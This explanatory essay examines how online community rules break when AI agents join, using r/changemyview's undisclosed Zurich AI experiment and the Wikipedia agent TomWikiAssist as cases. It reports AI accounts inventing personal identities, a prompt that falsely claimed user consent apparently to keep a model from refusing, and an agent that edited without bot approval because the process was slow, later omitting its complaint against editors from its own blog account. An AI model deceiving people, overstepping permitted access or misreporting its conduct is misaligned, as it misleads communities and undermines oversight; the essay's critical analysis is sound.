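# How online community norms built for human participants break when AI agents join

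## What community rules assume about their members

In an online community, people meet on a website to talk, answer each other's questions or build something together. Volunteers do most of the governing in many of the largest, including Wikipedia and Reddit's forums, and they wrote their rules with human members in mind. AI agents have now joined these communities. An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take many steps, such as posting or editing, without a person approving each one. Its operator is the person or organisation that sets it up and can stop it. Some agents take part in communities of people. *Do AI Agents Gossip?* (2026) describes others that post and reply to one another in public forums with little or no human authorship.

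Some rules written for human members work about as well on AI agents. Others stop working, or protect the agent from the members who have to put up with it. The difference depends mostly on what the rule's writers assumed about members.

### How volunteers govern

Grimmelmann (2015), in *The Virtues of Moderation*, sorted the work of moderators into four activities: exclusion (keeping some people out), pricing (making participation take money or effort), organizing (deciding which posts others see) and norm-setting (teaching members what the group expects, partly by honouring some posters and shaming others). Exclusion and organizing act on accounts and posts, so they work whether a person or an AI agent runs the account. Pricing and norm-setting work only if whoever runs the account minds the money, effort or shame involved.

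On Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, ordinary members do most of the moderation. They flag bad posts for moderators to review and vote on which questions to close. Moderators are volunteers, often elected, and Stack Overflow's *A Theory of Moderation* (2009) calls them "human exception handlers". They step in when the members' efforts fail, and they can lock posts, delete accounts or suspend them for a set time. There are never many moderators. In June 2012 the site had 12 for more than 1,300 flags a day, or over a hundred each (Stack Overflow, 2012).

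Wikipedia's sanctions follow a similar path from report to penalty. Under its blocking policy, as it stood in 2024, anyone may report a disruptive editor to the administrators, who are volunteers with extra powers. Administrators normally explain the rules and warn the editor before blocking, though they can skip the warning when an account exists only to cause trouble. A block stops the account from editing one page or the whole site, often for a day or a few days, but sometimes indefinitely. The blocked editor can appeal. Because blocks are meant to prevent further damage, not to punish, an administrator may lift one early if the editor agrees to stop and "appears to have learned from the matter".

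Online communities work out much of what their rules mean through conversation. Moderators argue over edge cases, members appeal decisions, and the group's idea of acceptable conduct shifts in the process. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) uses this point to argue against treating a language model with a written rulebook as sufficient for moderation. Newcomers also learn much of what the group expects by watching others and being corrected.

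### Civility rules

A civility rule governs how members treat one another, for instance by banning insults or harassment. Wikipedia also has a norm of assuming good faith, which means treating a member as sincere until there is clear evidence otherwise. The guideline is based on the claim that most people are trying to help and that simple reminders are enough to correct most of their mistakes. Newcomers who ignore local customs usually don't know them, and many follow them once someone explains the reasons. Patience with newcomers is worthwhile because an experienced editor who spends twenty minutes explaining may gain the community a member who won't need telling again.

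A member may care about being told off even on a site where nobody knows their name. In *Esteem, Identifiability and the Internet*, Brennan and Pettit (2004) argued that people want others to think well of them, and that this desire supports social norms even among people who use pseudonyms. The person behind a pseudonym still feels disapproval, though Brennan and Pettit conceded that the effect is weaker because people can drop a name that has gained a bad reputation or present themselves differently to different audiences.

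Civility rules assume that members can feel shame and learn from being corrected. A moderator cannot count on either with an agent. Whether a language model could feel anything like shame is disputed, and an agent retains a correction only if its operator built the software to save the correction and feed it back to the model later.

Agents can easily keep to the polite tone, but that creates another problem. *Follow the Rules (or Not)* (2026) listed norms for giving support in online health communities and made a first assessment of AI-generated text against them, in Reddit forums about recovery from opioid use. It advises moderators, who used to look only for posts that broke the rules, to also scrutinise text that "superficially and inappropriately conforms to norms". Among people, a kind and careful reply was weak evidence that the writer had taken care, but a model can produce the same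 reply without taking care. An agent can also stay courteous indefinitely, so a member who loses patience with it is the one who breaks the civility rule.

### Anti-accusation norms

Many communities also forbid members to call one another shills, liars, bots or fakes in public. Hacker News, a technology forum run by the investment firm Y Combinator, asks members in its guidelines not to post insinuations of shilling or astroturfing (faking popular support), saying that this "degrades discussion and is usually mistaken". It asks worried members to email the moderators instead, who will look at the data. Wikipedia has a milder rule, under which other editors may treat repeated allegations of bad faith as a personal attack if the accuser doesn't link to specific edits as evidence.

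The reasons predate both sites. In *Identity and Deception in the Virtual Community*, Donath studied the Usenet discussion groups of the 1990s, where trolls posed as sincere participants to start fights. In one motorcycling group, someone claiming to be a college junior asked whether a very powerful machine would make a good first bike, adding that his father would pay. Most readers thought he was trolling, but one worried that he was sincere, and the group never settled the question. In groups that had seen many trolls, people who asked honest, naive questions met angry accusations, and being called a troll hurt their standing even when the accusation was false. Donath described this with a term from biology, the "cost of probing". Checking whether a signal is honest takes effort, and it can do harm if the signaller turns out to be honest.

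Staying silent can also cause harm. In a group about cats, a male university student posing as a girl in eighth grade recommended spraying hydrogen peroxide at cats to stop them clawing the furniture. Some readers thought the advice reasonable until better-informed members publicly objected that it endangered the cats' eyes.

A norm against public accusations assumes that the accused is usually innocent and is a person with a reputation to lose. The first assumption depends on how many suspected accounts are fake. If one in twenty is fake, public accusations wrong nineteen people for each fake they catch. If ten in twenty are fake, the case for keeping quiet is much weaker, although each of the ten honest members is hurt just as badly. The norm also sends every suspicion to the moderators, who can keep up only while suspicions are rare.

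### Sockpuppet policies

A sockpuppet is an extra account that someone uses deceptively. Wikipedia's sockpuppetry policy has the short form "One editor, one account", and its full 2024 text applies the rules to the person across all their accounts. An editor who is allowed three reverts of other people's changes to a page does not get three more by opening a second account. A ban on one account also bans the person using it. Editors may use second accounts for reasons such as privacy or running a bot, but not to make a position look more popular than it is.

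Donath described the underlying idea as "one body, one identity". Online, a person can have as many identities as they have "time and energy to create". That limit helped moderators, because someone arguing under five names had to write five people's worth of comments in the time available to one person, and keep the five voices distinct. People still did it, but not on a large scale without help.

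An operator with fifty agents faces no such limit on writing time. In principle the policy still covers this case, since the rules apply per person and all fifty accounts belong to one operator, but the operator is hard to find. A few trusted volunteers can use a Wikipedia tool to compare the internet addresses behind different accounts, but it can only reveal a technical link, not rule one out. Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, its highest body for disputes, ruled in 2005 that when nobody can tell one user with sockpuppets from several users with similar habits, the community may treat them all as one. Editors are also supposed to weigh arguments instead of counting votes, which weakens a Sybil attack (gaining influence by creating many false identities), at least while somebody has time to read all the arguments.

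### Reputation systems

A reputation system gives members scores, badges, ratings or a visible history, which others use to decide whom to trust. Often it also gives members with higher reputations more powers. On Stack Overflow in 2009, a member with 15 points could flag a post, one with 2,000 could edit anybody's question or answer, and one with 10,000 could vote to delete questions. Members earned the points by convincing other members that they knew what they were talking about.

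A bad reputation only restrains people who can't escape it. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) model what happens when people can. Players meet in random pairs, and each cooperates or defects. Two cooperators get 1 point each and two defectors get nothing. A defector who meets a cooperator gets 2, and the cooperator loses 1. After every round, newcomers replace a fraction α of the players.

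If names are permanent, a simple rule keeps everyone cooperating: defect against anyone who broke the rule in the last round, and cooperate with everyone else, including newcomers. Breaking the rule gains a player 1 point now (2 instead of 1). The offender then loses 2 points in the next round (−1 instead of 1), because regaining good standing requires cooperating with a partner who defects. The offender is still in the game by then with probability 1 − α, so the expected loss is 2(1 − α). Cheating brings no net gain as long as this is at least 1, which means no more than half the players leave each round.

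Free name changes undo this. The offender takes the 2 points and returns under a new name, and everyone cooperates with them again. Players could still deter cheating by agreeing to stop cooperating for good after a single defection, but then one malicious player or one mistake would end cooperation for everyone. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population with a small rate of malice or mistakes, no stable arrangement does substantially better than distrusting every newcomer until they have accepted poor treatment for a while. The social cost in the title is the harm this does to honest newcomers.

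Requiring newcomers to earn their standing deters members from starting again only if earning it is a burden to them. A human member has to spend weeks of evenings answering questions, and nobody wants to do that twice. An operator can have twenty agents do this at once, overnight. Running the models costs money, so starting again isn't free, but it no longer takes up anyone's evenings.

Other members can also infer less from the score than they once could. Donath distinguished signals that are hard to send without having the trait they indicate, like a stag's big horns, from signals that anyone can send, like a T-shirt from a powerlifters' gym. A long record of useful answers used to be close to the first kind. If a model wrote the answers, they may still be good, but the record is now only weak evidence that the account belongs to a knowledgeable person who would be sorry to lose it.

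### Agents, bots and AI-assisted text

A bot is any account run by software, including simple scripts that use no language model. An account run by an AI agent is therefore a bot, though most of the bots that communities have known were nothing like agents. AI-assisted text is text that a person posts after a language model wrote or edited some of it. According to Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, Wikipedia's March 2026 guideline lets editors use a model's suggested refinements to their own writing after human review, provided the model adds no content of its own. Because a person has read the words and chosen to post them, moderators can question, warn or embarrass that person in the usual way.

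An AI agent can post a comment without a person reading the thread or approving the reply. Suppose an operator sets one up on a gardening forum and instructs it to help people with their tomatoes. Every half hour, a timer starts the program, which fetches the new comments in a thread and passes them to the language model, along with the operator's instructions and any notes saved from earlier runs. The model returns either a reply or a signal to do nothing. If there is a reply, the software posts it, saves a note and shuts down until the next run. The operator may be asleep when this happens, and nobody on the forum can tell from the comment alone how it was produced.

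An agent called TomWikiAssist wrote and edited Wikipedia articles in early March 2026. According to the agent's blog, as reported in Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook After Getting Banned*, its operator told it to edit Wikipedia, but it chose the articles itself and made changes without human approval. The blog is weak evidence of how involved the operator was. Editors were worried about AI agents more generally. Ilyas Lebleu, the editor who proposed the March guideline, told Reporters' Lab that "an AI agent can just run wild 24 hours per day."

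### Why the older bots fitted in

Software had been editing Wikipedia since 2002 without upsetting any of these norms, even at large scale. By 2013 a single program, Lsjbot, had created a million short articles across several language editions.

Wikipedia's bot policy, as it stood in 2024, tied each bot to a narrow job and a known person. Operators needed approval for each task before they ran it. They gave the bot a separate account, usually with "Bot" at the end of its name, and identified themselves prominently on its user page. Bots normally made fewer than twenty edits a minute. With few exceptions, unsupervised bots could not make changes that depend on context, including spelling corrections, because a script cannot foresee every case where an unusual spelling is right. Operators had to repair anything their bots broke and answer complaints without using the bot's account.

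The bot never needed to feel shame or fear for its reputation, because its operator could feel both. An AI agent that writes in a discussion makes context-dependent choices with every sentence, and its link to a responsible person can be very loose. *TomWikiAssist*, an account of the March affair in the newsletter The Wikipedian, reports that the agent gave out its operator's full name without being asked. It also points out that an agent could just as easily invent a name.

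Reddit's bots were less formal but just as predictable. WikiTextBot answered any post that linked to a Wikipedia page with a summary of the page, and other bots deleted posts that broke a forum's rules. These were rule-based scripts that people were unlikely to mistake for human members, but they still changed how people dealt with each other. *More chatter and less connection*, from the Terry College of Business, summarises a study by Hani Safadi, John Lalor and Nicholas Berente of Reddit communities in which bot activity grew between 2005 and 2019. Where content-posting bots multiplied, people came into contact with a wider range of other people but had fewer back-and-forth discussions. Where bots enforced the rules, the human members who used to establish and enforce norms became less central.

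### What to ask when an agent joins

Identifying which assumption failed is a useful first step in any particular case, because different failures call for different remedies. The agent may have had unlimited time, nothing to lose, no capacity to feel shame or learn from a warning, or an easy way to start again. More than one of these assumptions can fail at once. A longer probation does little about an account that can wait indefinitely, whereas requiring a named operator can ensure that someone has something to lose.

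It also matters who was harmed or given extra work. This may have been the moderators who read the complaints, a newcomer wrongly taken for a machine, a member the agent wrote about, or the operator, the one person who could switch it off. Another question is whether anyone disclosed the agent, which means telling the community that the account is automated or the text machine-written, and who is responsible for it. A community can set conditions for a disclosed agent, as Wikipedia did with its bots, but has to find an undisclosed one before it can do the same. The last question is whether the community then wrote a new rule, enforced an old one differently, asked members to prove they were human, or changed nothing and left the extra work to the moderators.

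## r/changemyview: undisclosed AI accounts in a debate forum

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments in r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people ask others to argue them out of an opinion. They did not tell the members or the volunteer moderators, and many of the comments included an invented life story. Members found out on 26 April 2025 from the CMV Mod Team's announcement, *META* (2025).

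A researcher reviewed each comment before it was posted, so the accounts were not strictly AI agents. Software did most of the other work, including choosing which posts to answer and picking the best of several draft replies. Readers had no way to tell these accounts from AI agents that posted without review.

### How the forum works

The forum opened in 2013 and had about 3.8 million members when the experiment became public. The original poster states a view and explains it in at least 500 characters. Under the rules that *Emergent Influence Networks in Good-Faith Online Discussions* (2023) describes, the poster must hold the view, show that they are open to changing it, and be willing to talk within three hours of posting. Anyone who replies directly to the post must challenge at least part of the view.

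A poster who changes their mind replies with a delta (the symbol Δ) and explains how and why. A script called DeltaBot confirms the award and keeps a leaderboard, according to *Winning Arguments* (2016), so deltas also work as a reputation system. In one discussion, a poster who argued that teachers of hard-to-staff subjects should earn more resisted at first, then gave a delta to someone who suggested raising every teacher's pay instead. *The Diversity of Argument-Making in the Wild* (2022) found deltas on roughly 1% of the 5.8 million forum replies it examined.

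The forum's Rule 2 bans rudeness and tells members who meet it to "report, not retaliate", as quoted in *Thread With Caution* (2022). *MoMoE* (2025), a paper on automated moderation, lists Rule 3 as "No bad-faith accusation". *Before Name-calling* (2018) had already noted that moderators deleted comments accusing other people of being unwilling to change their view. The moderators also banned bots and undisclosed AI-generated text, and they treated every comment from the Zurich accounts as a violation of Rule 5.

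Rule 3 seems to have covered accusations of being a machine as well. The moderators began their announcement with a note, headed "Rules Clarification for this Post Only", for members wondering how to discuss "fake AI accounts" without breaking Rule 3. They said the rule did not apply to discussion of the accounts in the announcement.

### How the researchers ran the accounts

The researchers later said they had started with 34 accounts, Ho reported in the Washington Post article *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*. Within two weeks Reddit had shadow-banned 21 of them, hiding their posts from everyone else. The remaining 13 together posted about 10 to 15 times a day.

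Sources differ on the number of comments. The Decoder, a news site, reports 1,783 comments and 137 deltas. Reddit later let the moderators release an archive. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyses this archive, which holds 1,532 comments from 33 accounts across 1,515 discussions.

The researchers described their method in an anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). A language model first screened out posts that a reply could not address without knowledge of events after 2023. The researchers then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three treatments:

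- **Generic:** the models saw only the post's title and text.
- **Personalization:** the models also received a guess at the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics.
- **Community Aligned:** the reply came from a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained further on comments that had earned deltas.

For each post, the software generated 16 candidate replies, and another model judged them in a knockout tournament. The winner was posted after a random delay of at least 10 minutes, usually around 15.

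A model guessed personal details about each poster from their last 100 posts and comments. 404 Media published the model's instructions in *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The researchers told the model to look for clues such as regional slang, local sports teams and references to college or parenting. They also told it, falsely, that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data". They may have included this claim to keep the model from refusing, since they immediately went on to tell it not to worry about ethics or privacy.

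The accounts also claimed personal identities. One wrote as a male survivor of statutory rape and described what had happened to him at 15. Another wrote "as a Black man" while criticising Black Lives Matter. Others posed as a trauma counsellor, a worker at a domestic violence shelter and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. In *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, the software developer Simon Willison highlighted one of the study's prompts, which barred the model from lying about facts but allowed it to make up a persona and past experiences.

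These inventions were common. Jaidka and Ahmed found first-person claims to an identity, such as a profession, an ethnicity or a history as a survivor, in 43% of the archived comments. They used a language model to label the comments, then checked 100 of its identity labels by hand and found no systematic errors. The researchers who ran the experiment said they checked every comment for harmful or unethical content, but this review evidently did little to stop the practice. Either they did not count a false account of rape as harmful or they missed it.

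### The comparison with human commenters

The draft reported these results:

| Source of the comment | Comments earning a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, Personalization | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| AI, Generic | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| AI, Community Aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human members | 2.7% | 2–3% |

The human figure covers only direct replies to a post and counts a delta awarded anywhere in the conversation that followed. This method favors the human members and helps explain why their figure of 2.7% is higher than the 1% found among all replies.

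Comments personalised using guesses about people's private characteristics did only 1.2 percentage points better than generic ones, well within the margin of error.

The gap between AI and human comments is much larger, but it doesn't come from a randomised comparison. The researchers randomly assigned posts to the three AI treatments, while human members chose which posts to answer and how much effort to put in. Many may have written only a sentence or two. The researchers partly dealt with this by comparing their results with the records of individual members who had made at least 30 comments in the previous year. Low-effort human comments can't explain the whole gap, because the personalised AI comments ranked in the 99th percentile of those members and in the 98th among experts with at least 30 deltas.

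Missing data is a bigger problem. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but discarded every post that later disappeared, which left 478. If posters who disliked the replies were more likely to delete their posts, the remaining ones would make the AI look more persuasive than it was. The draft also doesn't make clear whether the human figure excludes deleted posts.

As a rough check, The Decoder's totals imply that 7.7% of all the AI comments earned a delta, about half the average of the three rates in the table but still well above the human rate. This check is imperfect because the total probably includes comments on posts that users deleted before awarding any deltas, and because the researchers wrote the draft while the experiment was still running.

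It is also unclear how well a delta reflects anyone's beliefs. Posters award deltas in public, on a forum that expects open-mindedness, and nobody followed up to see whether the new views lasted. *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, an article in the University of Melbourne's magazine *Pursuit*, criticised the researchers for not controlling for bots, trolls or the way the delta system works.

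Other people's bots probably didn't distort the 2.7% human rate much. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites an estimate that AI wrote about 2.5% of a large sample of Reddit posts from January 2022 to July 2024. If a similar share of the "human" comments came from AI, and those were as persuasive as the researchers' AI comments, the true human rate would be slightly lower. Bots that posted views and awarded deltas would be a separate problem, because those deltas wouldn't reflect a real change of mind.

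The invented identities are the biggest problem with the comparison between the AI accounts and human members. The AI accounts could claim whatever past suited the argument. Some human members lie too, but most presumably rely on experiences they have actually had. The researchers did not report separate results for comments with and without an invented identity, so the draft doesn't show how much of the AI accounts' advantage came from better arguments and how much from false testimony.

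*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) has since provided better evidence that models can out-argue people. Its four experiments randomly assigned consenting participants to talk with a human persuader or an AI.

### The researchers' defence

The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. They also claimed to have honoured the "spirit" of the rule because a person had checked and posted every comment, according to a 404 Media report reposted by Administrata. They said that the university's ethics committee had approved the study.

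The committee approved the study but gave non-binding advice that the researchers did not follow. A university spokesperson told 404 Media that the committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The moderators also said that the researchers had switched from the "values based arguments" in their original plan to personalised ones without going back to the committee.

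The researchers' most serious argument was that their study was realistic. Most earlier studies had paid people to talk to a chatbot in an artificial setting. In forum replies that Ho quotes, the researchers said that studies based on consent "can't simulate how users behave when unaware of persuasive attempts".

That argument fits the forum less well than it might seem. The original posters had asked people to try to persuade them, but they didn't know that the person sharing a painful memory was a language model.

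Researchers can also hide a lot from people who have consented to a study. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, participants gave informed consent, but the researchers did not tell them whether their partner was a person or an AI. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 people to use a custom-built chatbot in daily life. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation.

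Velez and colleagues' results support the Zurich researchers' argument that realistic studies are worth doing, because persuasion in ordinary use can look very different from persuasion in a survey. But Velez and colleagues ran their realistic study with people who had signed up for it. Neither of these studies reproduces a public forum where members choose their own debates and assume they are arguing with humans. Asking for consent first would probably lose some realism, though much less than the Zurich researchers suggested.

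### Objections from the forum and from ethicists

The moderators said they would have refused permission. They called the forum "a decidedly human space" and objected to the profiling and to what they described as psychological manipulation. They also pointed out that OpenAI had studied AI persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on its members. That design is far less intrusive, although it can't show whether a live poster would have changed their mind.

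The moderators weren't against research in general. One told Retraction Watch that the forum was happy to give researchers data and help, especially when they asked beforehand (*Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025).

The information scientist Casey Fiesler called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at Oxford, told Ho that high social value can sometimes justify deception in research, but that informed consent underpins respect for persons. She also said that researchers should involve the communities they plan to study.

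Much of the disagreement was about whose harm counted. The university judged the risks, "e.g. trauma", to be minimal, which treats harm as something that happens to individual participants. The moderators replied that the experiment also affected the community. Sarah Gilbert, who studies online communities at Cornell, asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. On that view, the experiment could do serious damage even if no single poster suffered much, because everyone who read about it had a reason to doubt the personal stories posted there.

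The source of an argument matters more for testimony than for a point about teachers' pay, which a reader can assess without knowing who made it. Some people thought the source shouldn't matter at all, including a commenter on Retraction Watch's article who wrote that the effect came from the words and that everyone on the forum was pseudonymous anyway. But "this happened to me" is evidence only if it did happen to the writer, and members of a pseudonymous forum can rely on little except their trust that most people aren't making it up.

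Another commenter, drawing on the ethicist Sissela Bok, suggested a way to get consent without ruining the experiment. Researchers could ask a community whether it would accept a general type of deception for research, without saying when or how it would happen. The commenter expected r/changemyview to refuse, but said this didn't excuse researchers from asking.

Gilbert later wrote a statement with Michael Zimmer and Nathan Matias for the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, a group that defends outside research on technology. *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* calls the Zurich experiment unethical but argues that the public still needs experiments on technology. Their concern for such research makes sense, since a scandal like this gives platforms an easy reason to shut out careful researchers too.

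### After the announcement

The researchers contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the study was over. The moderators complained to the university and waited for its answer before telling members. The university replied that it had investigated and given the lead researcher a formal warning. It also said it had no legal power to stop publication, and that suppressing the results would be out of proportion to their importance.

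Two days after the announcement became public, Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said the company was preparing "formal legal demands". Lee did not immediately answer when Ho asked what those demands were. Reddit banned the remaining accounts and promised to improve its detection of inauthentic content.

By 30 April the researchers had decided not to publish. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that they also apologised and permanently stopped using the data. The university said its ethics committee would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities before experiments began.

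The moderators had wanted the study to go unpublished to deter other researchers. They partly got their wish, since the Zurich team never received credit for a published paper, but the findings still circulated. Retraction Watch hosted a copy of the draft after the original link stopped working, and Jaidka and Ahmed drew the material for their 2026 study from the moderators' own archive.

### Whether the forum's rules made detection harder

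In their draft, the researchers wrote that users "never raised concerns" that AI might have written the comments, and took this as a sign that AI-run accounts could blend into online communities. The inference is weak because Rule 3 discouraged members from raising such concerns in public. Members who suspected an account were supposed to tell the moderators privately. The researchers would not have seen those messages, or any public accusations that moderators removed quickly.

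The forum's norms may also have discouraged members from voicing a doubt, and perhaps from pursuing it at all. A poster who doubted the story of the man who said he had been abused at 15 would have risked breaking Rule 3 by asking whether he was real, and the question would have been cruel if the story were true. A poster who refused to engage might have looked unwilling to change their view.

Members might not have caught the accounts even if they had been free to speak. Jaidka and Ahmed found a recognisable style in the AI comments. About 93% disagreed with or corrected the other person, and 75% appealed to outside sources such as laws or research. In earlier studies of human comments on the forum, most comments made no claim to authority of any kind. But Jaidka and Ahmed analysed more than 1,500 AI comments together, while a typical poster met one of the accounts once. They also did not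 compare the AI comments with human comments from the same discussions, and plenty of people disagree and cite research, particularly on a debate forum.

Members would also have accused many innocent people. The researchers posted only 10 to 15 of the roughly 7,000 comments that appeared on the forum each day. Suppose members could spot 90% of AI comments and wrongly suspected only 5% of human ones, which would be very good for people judging short texts. Each day they would catch 9 to 13 of the researchers' comments and wrongly flag about 350 human ones. Even if AI already wrote 2.5% of all comments on the forum, only about a third of their accusations would be right.

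Open discussion can nevertheless help a group tell real from fake. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) studied r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum where members judge together whether something came from AI. On a scale where 100% meant that the community thought an item was AI-made, AI items averaged 73.7% and authentic ones 37.4%. Members were also growing more suspicious of everything, and the odds that they would mistake an authentic item for AI rose by about 16% a month. People come to r/RealOrAI to make such judgements, whereas on r/changemyview they would often be judging a person describing their own life.

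Private reports might have suited this case better than public accusations. The accounts rarely appeared twice in the same discussion, so any one poster had little to compare. Moderators who received several reports could have read an account's history and looked for a repeated style or contradictory life stories. Reporting would only have worked if members reported hunches and a volunteer had time to investigate them. It also would not have warned a poster who was about to award a delta.

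Reddit's own systems did better than anyone on the forum, removing 21 of the 34 accounts in the first two weeks without relying on accusations. But Lee said Reddit had not known about the experiment, so it had evidently banned those accounts without realising they were connected to one. The other 13 stayed active for months.

Rule 3 probably did make detection somewhat harder, because it kept members from sharing their doubts with each other. How much harder depends on whether anyone had doubts. The moderators could find out by counting the private reports they received about the accounts and the comments they removed under Rule 3 in the same discussions, but their announcement included neither number.

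## Wikipedia: an agent that filed a conduct complaint

The AI accounts on r/changemyview passed as people, and a researcher approved each comment before it appeared. TomWikiAssist, the AI agent that edited the English Wikipedia in March 2026, published its edits without review. It admitted it was an AI soon after an editor warned it, and an administrator blocked it for running without approval. After the block, it accused human editors of breaking Wikipedia's rules on civility, harassment and personal attacks.

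The agent's articles did little harm, and blocking its account was easy. According to The Wikipedian, the account caused "far more drama on its talk page than damage to the encyclopedia". Editors had more trouble in the argument afterwards, deciding how to treat an account that cited their own rules at them and which person to hold responsible for it.

### From the first edit to the block

TomWikiAssist ran on Claude, Anthropic's language model. Its operator was Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of the financial modelling firm Covexent. The agent was also Jacobs's personal assistant and handled research and scheduling, according to its blog, *Tom’s Notes*, by tom-assistant (2026). On Wikipedia it wrote about AI safety and long-term forecasting, including articles on Long Bets, a site for public wagers about the future, and Constitutional AI, a method of training models with written principles.

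Volunteers called patrollers review every new Wikipedia article. On 6 March they recognised the agent's writing as AI-generated, The Wikipedian reports. One editor left a standard warning that an edit looked like a chatbot's work and might contain invented citations. The editor posted it on the account's talk page, where others can leave messages for whoever runs the account.

In *Being Flagged* (tom-assistant, 2026), dated 7 March, the agent called the warning reasonable, though it noted that the editor had recognised a pattern without checking the citations. It said that it had looked up each source in online databases, and that its real errors were things like wrong years and doubtful judgements about which subjects deserved an article. This account is weak evidence, because a language model can describe checks it never made. The Wikipedian judged the Long Bets article a competent summary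 that could get past a casual reviewer but not an expert. Editors later replaced the article with a redirect.

After the warning, the agent added the notice "This account is operated by an AI agent" to its user page and wrote that it took responsibility for the accuracy of what it added. In the blog post, it admitted that it should have disclosed this from the start, because reviewers who know how a text was produced can decide how closely to check it. But editors still could not tell from the notice which person was responsible. The agent's promise gave them little assurance, since the agent had nothing to lose by breaking it.

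Editors also tried twice to stop the agent with text aimed at its model, and the first attempt appeared to work. Ilyas Lebleu, an administrator who edits as Chaotic Enby, then blocked the account for running an unapproved bot.

Accounts disagree about when the agent started editing. Gizmodo reported that the agent wrote it had been "editing for weeks" before anyone flagged it. The Wikipedian and IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) both put its first edits in the first week of March. Their date is more credible because Wikipedia keeps a public, time-stamped list of each account's edits, whereas an agent can judge how long it has been doing something only from its saved notes.

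The block probably fell between 6 and 9 March, because it came a few days before the renewed questioning that the agent described in a 12 March post. Editors didn't ban AI-written article text until 20 March. Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia’s AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026) mistakenly dates that ban to March 2025, which would mean it was already in force when the agent arrived.

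### Questions, a complaint and a closed talk page

Blocked accounts can usually still edit their own talk pages, which gives people a place to appeal. A few days after the block, Lebleu asked on TomWikiAssist's talk page what the agent had been for, in case it was still running. The agent replied at length a day later and named its operator.

Lebleu also asked whether Jacobs had told the agent to edit Wikipedia or it had decided to itself. The agent answered that Jacobs had set only a general direction, and repeated this in its 12 March post, *The Interrogation* (tom-assistant, 2026). Another editor asked the agent to identify Jacobs's accounts on LinkedIn and the code-sharing site GitHub, but it declined. The editor then emailed the agent's account to ask "Is this Bryan?" and got no reply.

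The agent responded to the editors with a new section on its talk page, partly titled "Conduct concerns". It made three charges:

- **Civility:** an editor had called it a "clanker", a term of abuse for robots.
- **Harassment:** the attempt to halt it was "targeted interference with a contributor's ability to participate in a talk page discussion".
- **Personal attacks:** requests for its operator's identity were an attack on a private individual.

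The block kept the agent from posting on the noticeboard where editors report one another's conduct, so it asked "any uninvolved editor" to consider filing the complaint for it. An administrator then revoked its access to the talk page as well.

*The Interrogation* called the block fair but presented the questioning as hostile. It left out the conduct complaint, as The Wikipedian pointed out. The agent also posted about the affair on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

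### How a bot gets approval

Wikipedia's bot policy, in its 2024 version, treats software as a bot if it needs no further human decisions once someone has launched it. TomWikiAssist fits that description. An operator who wants to run a bot properly has to go through several steps:

1. The operator, who should already be an editor in good standing with experience of similar work, registers a separate account for the bot.
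2. The operator files a public request that states exactly what the bot will do, how often it will run and whether anyone will supervise it. The request should also show that other editors want the task done.
3. Editors ask questions and raise objections. The Bot Approvals Group, a set of technically skilled volunteers whom the community has approved, oversees the discussion.
4. A member of the group usually authorises a short trial. The operator checks the trial edits and repairs any mistakes.
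5. The group approves or declines the task. If it approves, another trusted volunteer marks the account as a bot, which hides its edits by default from the feed of recent changes.

Any administrator can block an unapproved bot without further discussion.

The agent later admitted that it had skipped the process because the process was slow, according to Malwarebytes. A request would almost certainly have failed anyway, because "Write about whatever you find interesting" is not a precise task and unsupervised bots normally aren't allowed to make changes that depend on context. Editors had also adopted a guideline on 24 November 2025 against using language models to write new articles from scratch (Willison, 2025). The group can turn down such a request without a trial.

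The agent defended its work mainly by saying that its edits were accurate and had verifiable sources. Even if that was true, it didn't excuse the lack of approval. An editor quoted in the bot policy compares approval to a driving licence, without which "you can get in trouble even if your driving skills are fine". Other editors have to deal with a bot's work before they know how good it is, and checking it takes time. Wikipedia's essay on large language models describes an "informal social contract" under which editors put real effort into their contributions so that others don't have to clean up after them. An agent can write an article in minutes, and a volunteer may then spend an evening checking its citations.

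### Why human pace is hard to police

Editors had been voicing worries about agents since mid-February in a discussion titled "AI agents are coming - what's the current state of protection?" By the time The Wikipedian wrote about it, more than 36 people had posted over 140 comments. Some argued that Wikipedia's rule on "bot-like editing" already covered agents. Under that rule, editors may treat very fast semi-automated editing as a bot's work even when a person is doing it. Others replied that an agent can cause concern without editing fast or in bulk.

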